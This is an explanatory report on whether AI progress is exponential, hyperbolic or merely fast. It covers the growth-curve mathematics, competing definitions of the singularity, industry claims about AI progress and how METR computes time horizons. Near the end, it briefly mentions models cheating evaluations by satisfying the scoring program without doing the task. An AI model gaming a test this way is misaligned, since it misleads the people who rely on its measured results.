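# Is AI progress exponential, hyperbolic or merely fast? How to test a claim about the "singularity"

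## What exponential, hyperbolic and merely fast growth look like

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence improves so fast, or passes human intelligence by so much, that ordinary expectations about the future no longer hold. People who say that it is near, or that it has begun, mean different things by the word. Many of them claim that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is exponential, faster than exponential, or heading to infinity at some date in the coming decades. These claims can be tested, at least in principle, because the curves they describe lead to different predictions. The mathematics is mostly about how long a quantity takes to double, and whether that doubling time stays the same, lengthens or shrinks.

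### Five shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. The formula is A(t) = A₀ + bt, where A₀ is the starting level and b is the amount added per period. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so going from 200 to 400 takes twice as long as going from 100 to 200.

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period: A(t) = A₀ · 2^(t/D), where A₀ is the starting value and D is the doubling time. Textbooks usually write this as A₀e^(kt), with D = 0.693/k. An example is compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), states that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for the past decade. At fourfold a year, compute doubles every six months.

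Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Double-exponential growth, A(t) = A₀^(e^(ct)), is a mild form. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares every year grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The doubling time halves each year but never reaches zero, and the quantity remains finite at every date.

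Hyperbolic growth has the form A(t) = C/(t* − t)^p, where p is above zero and t* is a date. As t approaches t*, the denominator goes to zero and A goes to infinity. Mathematicians call t* a finite-time singularity, or a vertical asymptote. When p is 1, A doubles every time the remaining time halves. If t* is eight years away, the next doubling takes four years, then two years, then one, and infinitely many doublings fit into the eight years. The doubling time shrinks by a fixed fraction with each doubling, rather than each year as in the squaring example. Since the doublings come faster and faster, the doubling time also shrinks faster and faster, which is why A goes to infinity by a finite date.

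Finally, the S-curve, or logistic curve, A(t) = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), levels off at a ceiling K. It follows the equation dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where dA/dt is the speed at which A grows. When A is one percent of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is only one percent below that of a true exponential, a difference too small to detect in any realistic data. The doubling from a quarter of the ceiling to half takes about 1.6 times as long as the early ones, and it is the last full doubling, because A approaches K but never reaches it. The curve passes half the ceiling at t₀, its inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest.

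| Shape | Doubling times | On an ordinary plot | On a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each twice as long as the last | Straight line | Rises, then flattens |
| Exponential | Constant | Ever steeper, never vertical | Straight line |
| Double-exponential | Shrink towards zero but never get there | Ever steeper, never vertical | Bends upward, itself an exponential |
| Hyperbolic | Shrink by a fixed fraction with each doubling | Turns vertical at t* | Bends upward and still turns vertical at t* |
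| S-curve | Nearly constant, then longer, then endless | An S | Straight line that bends over and goes flat |

On a logarithmic plot, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, say 1, 10, 100, 1,000. This plot is better for judging claims about acceleration, because the slope is the percentage growth rate and people can easily see whether a line is straight. Readers still need to check which quantity is on the axis. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, takes the logarithm of one capability measure before fitting any curves, so a "linear" fit is an exponential in the original units and an "exponential" fit is a double exponential.

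The time axis matters too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* did much to popularize the idea of the singularity, has published charts with logarithmic scales on both axes and time counted backwards from the present. Critics extended the straight line on one such chart, which implied that the singularity would arrive immediately. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension invalid because a straight line on a logarithmic plot can be extended into the future only if the time axis is linear, and only while the underlying technologies last. He is right, and this condition on the time axis rules out a fair number of dramatic charts.

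### One equation for slow, steady and explosive growth

Most of these curves come out of a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^m

The exponent m determines how much the speed of growth changes when A doubles. If m is 0, the speed stays the same and growth is linear. If m is ½, the speed rises by about 41 percent and growth is quadratic, like t². If m is 1, the speed doubles, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If m is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, covers all these cases. Ord calls the exponent r, but this report uses m to avoid confusion with the returns parameter r, a separate quantity that economists estimate for AI research.

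Doubling times make it easier to see why A reaches infinity in finite time if m is even slightly above 1. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1 − m) times as long as the one before. When m = 1, that factor is 1, so every doubling takes the same time. When m = 2, it is ½, so if the first doubling takes 1 year, the next takes ½ year, then ¼, and the whole endless series adds up to 2 years. Any factor below 1, even 0.99, gives a finite total. A reaches infinity at t* = 1/((m − 1)kA₀^(m − 1)), counted from the start. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones derive this formula for the case k = 1.

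Aghion, Jones and Jones also name the two kinds of super-exponential growth. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every moment, as in the squaring example. A "Type II" explosion reaches infinity in finite time. The equation with A^m can produce only Type II explosions, because its growth is exponential when m equals 1 and hyperbolic as soon as m is above 1. Other equations can produce Type I explosions.

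People apply this equation to AI because AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, so a higher A may make A grow faster. This feedback loop alone does not determine m, which would be below 1 if the remaining problems got harder faster than better systems sped up research.

### Two common mistakes

An exponential has no "knee" where it stops crawling and shoots up, though writers on technology often say that it does and that we have just reached it. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years. On an ordinary plot, the last year accounts for almost nine tenths of the rise, so the knee seems to lie near the end of year two. If the plot is extended to four years, the old peak sits at an eighth of the new height, in the part that now looks flat, and the apparent knee has moved a year to the right. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly's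 essay on the blog The Technium, argued two decades ago that an exponential plotted up to the present will always seem to be going vertical about now, whenever it is plotted.

In his reply, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but based his claim on the effects of growth rather than the shape of the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings from 10 million nodes had far larger consequences. This is a fair defence of the idea that steady growth can have sudden effects. But the threshold then depends on what the technology does at a given size, and nobody can find it by looking at the curve.

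Growth could have a different kind of knee if it were really an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis suggests reading Kurzweil's knee as the point where an S-curve begins to diverge from the matching exponential, which would leave only about another factor of ten of growth. This assumes that natural exponentials always turn out to be S-curves. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how high the ceiling is.

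Kelly's argument refutes only a singularity inferred from exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth does have a special date, t*, which stays the same however one draws the graph.

The other mistake is to treat t* as a prediction that something will become infinite. Hardly anyone expects that, although some people dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical becomes infinite. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) lists nine meanings of the term and notes that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. Ord doubts that anybody working in the field expects it. The usual reading comes from physics, where a singularity in a model shows that the model must break down before that point because some neglected effect has taken over. Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, treat the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime.

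A hyperbola can still be a good model for a while, just as an exponential is a good model of bacteria in a dish until the food runs low. It is useful if it describes growth across several factors of ten better than an exponential does, even if it fails near t*. So a hyperbolic fit with t* in, say, 2030 amounts to the claim that growth will keep accelerating for some time but stop accelerating before 2030.

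### A worked example

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every 4 months, which is close to real figures. The evaluation group METR measures the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon currently doubles about every 3.6 months.

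Suppose instead that the first doubling still takes 4 months, but each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the last: 3.6 months, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. This rule comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, though the forecast started from 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to constant doubling times, 45 percent to shrinking ones and 10 percent to each doubling taking 10 percent longer than the last. Jurkovic's figures were 50, 40 and 10 percent.

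With shrinking doublings, the time that n of them take is

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 40(1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero and the total approaches 40, so the size tends to infinity as month 40 approaches. The size at month t is (40/(40 − t))^6.58 times the starting level, which is a hyperbola with p = 6.58. This corresponds to an m of about 1.15 in the previous section's equation, compared with about 0.86 for the lengthening rule and 1 for constant doubling times.

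| Months from start | Doublings lengthen by 10% (m ≈ 0.86) | Doublings stay at 4 months (m = 1) | Doublings shrink by 10% (m ≈ 1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 12 | 7 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 31 times | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 | 106 times | 512 times | 3.8 million times |

After half a year the exponential and the hyperbola differ by 3 percent, and after a year by about 30 percent, which a rough measure of capability could easily hide. After two years they differ by a factor of more than six, and after three years by a factor of more than 7,000. A good fit to a year or so of results is therefore very weak evidence of which curve progress is following, even though the choice of curve greatly changes the forecast for later years.

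Two features of the shrinking rule deserve suspicion. First, the date of infinity is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, 4/0.1 = 40 months, whatever the starting level. A system that can manage one-second tasks and one that can manage one-year tasks both reach infinity at month 40. Second, the date depends heavily on the rate of shrinkage, which is hard to measure. At 5 percent per doubling instead of 10, the date moves to month 80. The rule must also fail at some point, since a doubling takes 12 days by month 36 and 3 days by month 39. Long before month 40, some part of building and testing AI systems would be unable to go that fast.

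### What "merely fast" covers

Progress is merely fast when its doubling time neither stays fixed nor keeps shrinking. This can happen on the steep part of an S-curve, or in a burst after a single invention, when progress jumps or speeds up for a time and then slows again. Doubling times measured across the start of such a burst will shrink, as they would under hyperbolic growth.

Epoch AI's study shows how hard it is to tell these patterns apart as they happen. On three of its four capability measures, the best predictor of later results was a pair of straight lines with a jump between them, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single jump like this is not evidence of continuing acceleration. If the steeper line lasts, progress has moved to a faster exponential, and if it fades, the speedup was a temporary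 burst.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and put its inflection point in June 2025. An S-curve has less than one doubling left after its inflection point, but Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons still doubling every few months in November 2026, so the fit has failed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani also make a more general argument, which still holds. If capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve and taking off as the previous one levels out, the total can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving. Growth flattens after the last one, and the earlier data can't be used to predict when that will happen.

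## Establish which claim the word "singularity" is making

Growth curves only help to test claims about growth, and people who use the word "singularity" often mean something else. Sandberg finds three main groups of meanings: accelerating technological progress, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events, and an explosion of intelligence as smart machines design smarter ones. In principle, any of these could happen without the other two, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

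### What the original authors meant

The oldest text that people usually quote is Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam, also a mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers usually attribute the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam did not use quotation marks or specify which of them made it.

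The passage contains no formula, cause or date, but it may use "essential singularity" as a technical term. In complex analysis, which studies functions of complex numbers, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any region around an essential singularity, however small. A hyperbola, by contrast, simply shoots up to infinity at t*. If the two mathematicians had the technical meaning in mind, they were thinking more of a breakdown in predictability than of infinite growth.

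In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats as the basic argument for a singularity. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but it doesn't establish how much better. If each generation improved by half as much as the one before, the total improvement would level off at twice the first improvement.

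The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the word its present use in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the passage quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that the world would then pass far beyond our understanding. He compared this transition to the centre of a black hole. Physicists call that point a singularity, and Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that our ability to predict the future would break down there.

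A decade later, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence could arise. A computer could become superhuman, or a large network could do so together with its users. People could do so through close links with computers or through biological changes to their brains. Vinge called this superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". He thought von Neumann had considered only normal progress, which without superhumanity would bring a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

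Vinge's definition requires no particular growth curve. In notes for the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) wrote that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". His argument in another talk that year (Vinge, 2005) required exponential growth in computer hardware to last only long enough to create our successors. Vinge's singularity would still have happened if growth followed an S-curve and flattened soon afterwards.

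It is less clear how much predictability would disappear. The conference notes describe the world beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable" than before. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) went further and said later events would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. In an interview that Elon University quotes, he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable". The milder claim is easier to defend. Vinge himself did not consistently follow the stronger one, since his 1993 essay discusses human extinction, immortality and much faster progress as possible results.

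Kurzweil, in contrast, derives his singularity from growth curves. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defines it as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil argued that progress is exponential because each stage of technology provides the tools for the next, and that the exponential rate itself grows exponentially because success attracts more money and effort. He supported this with charts of computing speed over the twentieth century. He expected the growth to look vertical to ordinary humans but remain finite at every moment. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec about the mathematics of the singularity, he again doubted that anything would literally become infinite.

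In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that the pace of innovation doubles every decade and the power of information technology about every year. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. A pace that doubles every ten years would give about 14,800 years, and the larger figure fits his view that the acceleration is itself speeding up.

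Kurzweil's definition differs from Vinge's in two other ways. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) called the event a merger between human and machine intelligence. He also wrote, in his essay on accelerating returns, that we can make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity", whereas Vinge chose the word partly because he thought we could not.

Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it goes to infinity. His argument has three steps. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will lead to superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent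 human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

Chalmers also excludes "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. This makes his argument hard to refute. If governments banned AI research and no superintelligence appeared, that would not contradict his conclusion.

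### Where the definitions conflict

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided believers in a singularity into three schools. He called Kurzweil's school Accelerating Change and Vinge's the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Good and Yudkowsky belonged to the third, the Intelligence Explosion. The table compares this third school's definition with those of the other authors.

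| Author | What grows | Shape | Trigger | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, on von Neumann | Pace of technology and of changes in human life | Accelerating, with no formula | None given | None | A long slowdown in technological change |
| Good | Machine intelligence | Not specified | A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity | Probably before 2001 | Such a machine appears but cannot design much better ones |
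| Vinge | Intelligence, past the human level | None needed | Greater-than-human intelligence of any kind | 2005 to 2030 | No such intelligence by the end of 2030, or people still foresee events well after it arrives |
| Kurzweil | Pace of innovation and power of information technology | Exponential or double-exponential, always finite | Machines match human intelligence and people merge with them | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the singularity | Doubling times lengthen and no new technology shortens them again |
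| Yudkowsky | Intelligence | A chain reaction, not necessarily smooth | Technology that improves on human intelligence | None in 2007 | Each improvement leads on average to less than one more |
| Chalmers | Machine intelligence | Not specified | AI more intelligent than any human | Human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 | Such AI exists for decades, nothing blocks its use, and no superintelligence follows |

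Yudkowsky argued that the mild versions of the three schools support one another, while the strong versions tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend the trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. This fits the strong version of Accelerating Change, in which smooth curves let us date new technologies fairly precisely. But the strong Event Horizon thesis rules out any such description, because we would have to be as smart as the AI to know what it will do. Under the strong Intelligence Explosion thesis, the old trend would not hold, because superhuman minds would make progress much faster.

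People often merge the claims without noticing. Patrizia DiLucchio, who hosted the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), introduced the term as both the "geometric rate" of technological growth and the idea that this growth will lead to a superhuman machine. Technology could grow at a geometric, or exponential, rate for decades without producing superhuman machines, a future Vinge described as a glut of riches.

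Conversely, steady progress can look sudden. Sandberg formalizes a suggestion of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays the same. If humans score 100 on some scale and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines draw level after 45 years without any acceleration. People may still experience this as a sudden leap, because they barely notice differences between machines far below the human level. Surprise when machines overtake humans is therefore poor evidence of exponential growth, let alone hyperbolic growth.

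One meaning in Sandberg's survey reverses the usual claim. Some writers, including Modis, use "singularity" for the inflection point of an S-curve, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Yudkowsky objected to a similar definition because it gives no reason to care about that moment. An advantage of the inflection-point definition is that later data can show whether a claim using it was right.

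An intelligence explosion need not be hyperbolic either. In Yudkowsky's strong version, it works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten. If the average is 1 or higher, the total has no limit. But suppose the average is 1.1, each improvement adds the same amount, and every round takes the same time. Each round then produces ten percent more improvements than the last, which is ordinary exponential growth. Growth would reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds got shorter or the improvements got bigger.

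Chalmers treats shorter rounds as a separate idea, the "speed explosion". Suppose AI systems take over chip design, and doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work at human speed. After the first doubling, the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Speed therefore follows a hyperbola with p = 1 that reaches infinity at year four.

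Chalmers then adds that each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. Intelligence also reaches infinity at year four, but it rises far more slowly than speed. After ten generations, with about a day and a half left, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Anyone who claims a hyperbolic singularity therefore has to specify whether speed, intelligence or something else is supposed to reach infinity.

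Forethought's recent *three types of intelligence explosion* also splits up the feedback loop. The first type needs AI to improve only AI software, the second also needs it to improve chip technology, and the third needs it to improve chip production as well. Better software can arrive as soon as somebody trains a new model, but new chip factories take much longer to build, so the three types would happen at different speeds.

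### How the dated predictions have fared

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and his prediction was the first to fail. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted, partly by extrapolating hardware trends, that the singularity would come by 2021. That date has also passed, though Yudkowsky had marked the article obsolete by the time Chalmers cited it in 2010.

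Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) repeated this and still thought the singularity the most likely near-future outcome, barring a catastrophe. The window has four years left. Whether the prediction comes true could depend on which of his standards one applies. The 1993 essay refers only to greater-than-human intelligence, and there is already a case that this exists in some fields. Kahn (2026), *Fortune*'s AI editor, reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers in October 2026, all generated by an unreleased model, on more than 370 outstanding problems. Vinge's 2007 talk set the much higher standard of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

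Vinge also described what we would see if no singularity were coming, which few other forecasters of one have done. In 1993 he suggested that hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did stall in that decade, but chips that do many calculations at once kept computing power rising. In his 2005 notes he added failing software projects and weak demand for hardware as symptoms. He also proposed a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. If hardware doubled in effectiveness every two years, software would then improve by a fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in what computers can do.

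In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He usually gives the date as 2029 and puts the singularity at 2045, and his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. Language models can already pass for human in short text chats, but Kurzweil meant the test to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a human's, which takes much longer and harder questioning to establish. The 2029 prediction is therefore still open, and it looks far less outlandish than it did in 2005. Even in 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

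The 2045 date has a weaker basis. Kurzweil chose it because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The trend line has no break at that threshold. With computing power doubling about once a year, a threshold of a million would have put the singularity at about 2035, and a threshold of a trillion at about 2055. If the trend holds until 2045, that will support Kurzweil's curve but won't show that history ruptured that year.

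### What people mean by it now

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the word in several of these senses. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that we were "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. The event horizon is Vinge's image, and it suggests that nobody can see what lies ahead. Yet Altman also forecast what AI would be able to do in 2026 and 2027. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve, which is Kurzweil's claim in nearly the same terms.

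By July 2026 Altman was more definite. *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* (Mullick, 2026) reports that he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mullick interprets this as a claim about the feedback loop, in which developers use AI to write software, do research and improve the systems behind the next models. On this reading, Altman was describing the early part of Good's explosion. Sceptics replied that people still set the objectives, build the infrastructure and evaluate the results. This is a good objection to the claim that an intelligence explosion is under way, since such an explosion depends on machines doing the design work. It is a weaker objection to the claim that technology is accelerating, which could be true with people fully in charge.

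Five months later, in an interview published on December 6, Altman said humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He said that as models get much smarter than people, it becomes hard to have intuitions about what they can do and how quickly. He wanted governments to limit how far AI outpaces human intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He also wanted limits on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems.

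The July and December statements contradict each other if "singularity" means the same thing in both. They are compatible if Altman meant in July that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in December that machines too smart for us to predict were still to come. The second meaning is close to Vinge's, except that Altman thinks the loss of predictability depends partly on policy, while Vinge thought competition would make the singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all.

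Other industry leaders have been just as confident but have explained less. Kahn quotes Elon Musk as saying in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", which would fit any of the definitions. Musk and Altman have both said that humans may eventually have to merge with computers, an idea central to Kurzweil's version. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, put humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase suggests gradual progress but doesn't specify what he would measure or what would count as reaching the singularity.

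Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. According to Kahn, Clark used a definition he credited to Vinge, in which AI speeds up science so much that humans struggle to keep up. This is a weaker claim than the one in Vinge's 1993 essay, because people can fall behind without machines surpassing them in general. It may already be true in mathematics, since working through the proofs that OpenAI published in October could take months or years. But a backlog in one field is compatible with steady exponential growth or a single burst of results.

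The most specific claim came from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, who wrote to investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". Stripe supported this with business data. The number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled, and new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 percent in a year, the biggest jump ever. The typical business that joined in 2026 also had 50 percent more revenue than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

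These numbers fit the accelerating-change meaning best, because they concern the pace of economic activity rather than the intelligence of machines. Kahn links the surge to one-person firms, whose number has risen 20 percent since 2025, and to AI tools that let one person do the work of several employees. But a useful new tool could cause a one-time jump like this, so the numbers are weak evidence even for accelerating change. Stripe's data would show continuing acceleration only if the growth rate itself kept rising for several more years.

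### Whether the word needs a threshold

People often complain that nobody can check when the singularity starts. Sanders notes that it has no agreed measurable threshold, and the Collisons themselves called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling made a similar complaint years ago in a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2004). He called the singularity a problem of definitions and pointed out that the world was "still intelligible". His point about intelligibility came too early to count against Vinge, who predicted the singularity would come no earlier than 2005.

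Vinge expected some of this vagueness. In his 2005 notes he contrasted a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours, with a "soft takeoff" lasting years, whose beginning and end people might dispute. Disagreement about whether a soft takeoff has begun doesn't make the idea meaningless. Historians also disagree about when the Industrial Revolution started, but they can argue about output and wages. Anyone who says the singularity has begun should likewise be able to name the quantity that changed.

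Vinge's defenders can answer that the word refers to something real that growth figures leave out: people can no longer foresee what is coming. The SF Encyclopedia mentions the usual reply, that earlier cultures could not have predicted our networked world either. That is true, but Vinge had a deeper kind of ignorance in mind. A medieval scholar who could not have predicted the telephone could still have understood an explanation of one, but no explanation would help a flatworm appreciate opera. It is uncertain whether superhuman AI would leave us in the flatworm's position, especially if AI systems are good at explaining things.

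Researchers could measure the milder kind of unpredictability by asking forecasters about AI one, two and five years ahead and finding the point at which the forecasts become no better than guesses. Suppose forecasters can see three doublings ahead. If progress doubles every four months, their horizon is one year, and it stays there as long as growth remains exponential. Under hyperbolic growth with p = 1, three doublings take up seven eighths of the time left before t*, so the horizon shrinks to zero at t*. Vinge's singularity could arrive with less warning, because the horizon might hold steady for years and collapse only when machines overtake us.

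In December 2026 Altman said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, which puts his own horizon at little more than two years. That single figure is consistent with all of these cases. To find out whether the horizon is getting closer, we would need comparable forecasts from earlier years, scored against what happened.

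## Choose a measure of AI progress and check what its scale does to the curve

The scale used to measure a quantity can change the shape of its growth curve. This is rarely a problem with money or computing power, whose units mean the same thing at every size, but intelligence has no such unit. Ord points out that even if researchers agreed on how to rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have no agreed way to turn the ranks into numbers.

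### The same chess games on three scales

Chess shows the problem well because its scores have an exact meaning. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the odds that the higher-rated player will win. Leaving draws aside, the odds are 10^(gap/400) to 1, so 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten and about 120 extra points double them. Suppose a program starts with the same rating as a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year.

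| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games. The program's progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, with a doubling time of 2.4 years. In the share of games won, it follows the upper half of an S-curve and seems to be slowing to a stop. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength in the underlying statistical model, with constants added to make the numbers resemble an older rating system. Some papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress in other fields, but Ord notes that they could equally have called it exponential.

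### What survives a change of scale

The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, so a claim that AI progress is super-exponential is incomplete without the scale on which progress is measured.

A finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity at t*, the other does too. In the earlier example of a hyperbola with t* eight years away, each of the infinitely many doublings raises the base-2 logarithm by 1, so the logarithm also goes to infinity at year eight.

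This helps less in practice than one might hope. Three days before t*, the quantity has grown about a thousandfold, but its logarithm has only reached 10, so anyone watching the logarithm would have seen nothing very dramatic. Ord's result also describes what happens in the limit, which real data never reach.

The result does not cover scales with a ceiling, such as percentages. A percentage reaches at most 100, even if a measure with no ceiling goes to infinity.

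### How a measure can reach infinity harmlessly

An AI system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. If it reaches 100%, it never fails, so the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite even if nothing else about the system has changed.

Now suppose that reliability starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. The number of tasks per failure after t months is 100/(10 − t). It is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. This is exactly a hyperbola, with p = 1 and t* at month 10, even though reliability rises linearly. People who tracked only the number of tasks per failure would see its doubling time shrink and might conclude that an intelligence explosion was under way.

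Ord makes this point with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, and calls the result a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates he used. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

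In practice, reliability might never reach 100%, since the last few kinds of failure can be the hardest to remove. If the failure rate halved every year instead, the number of tasks per failure would double every year. That is exponential growth, and there is no date at which it becomes infinite.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon has more intuitive units than Elo points. METR begins with tasks that a program can score automatically. The suite behind the chart had 228 of them until the chart's last update in May, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

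METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, each AI model attempts every task several times, and the scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff check suspicious attempts for cheating, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

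The last step fits a curve to each model's results. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to this one:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, a model with h = 8 hours and β = 1 succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, P follows an S-curve, which shows how success changes with task length rather than growth over time.

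METR's method does not use a model's release date in the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so it does not force the horizons to grow exponentially. But the formula puts the horizon on a scale like the odds column in the chess table. The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds at every task length. The share of eight-hour tasks that the model solves would rise from 50% to 67% with the first doubling, to 80% with the second and to 89% with the third. The same test results can therefore show horizons doubling and scores levelling off.

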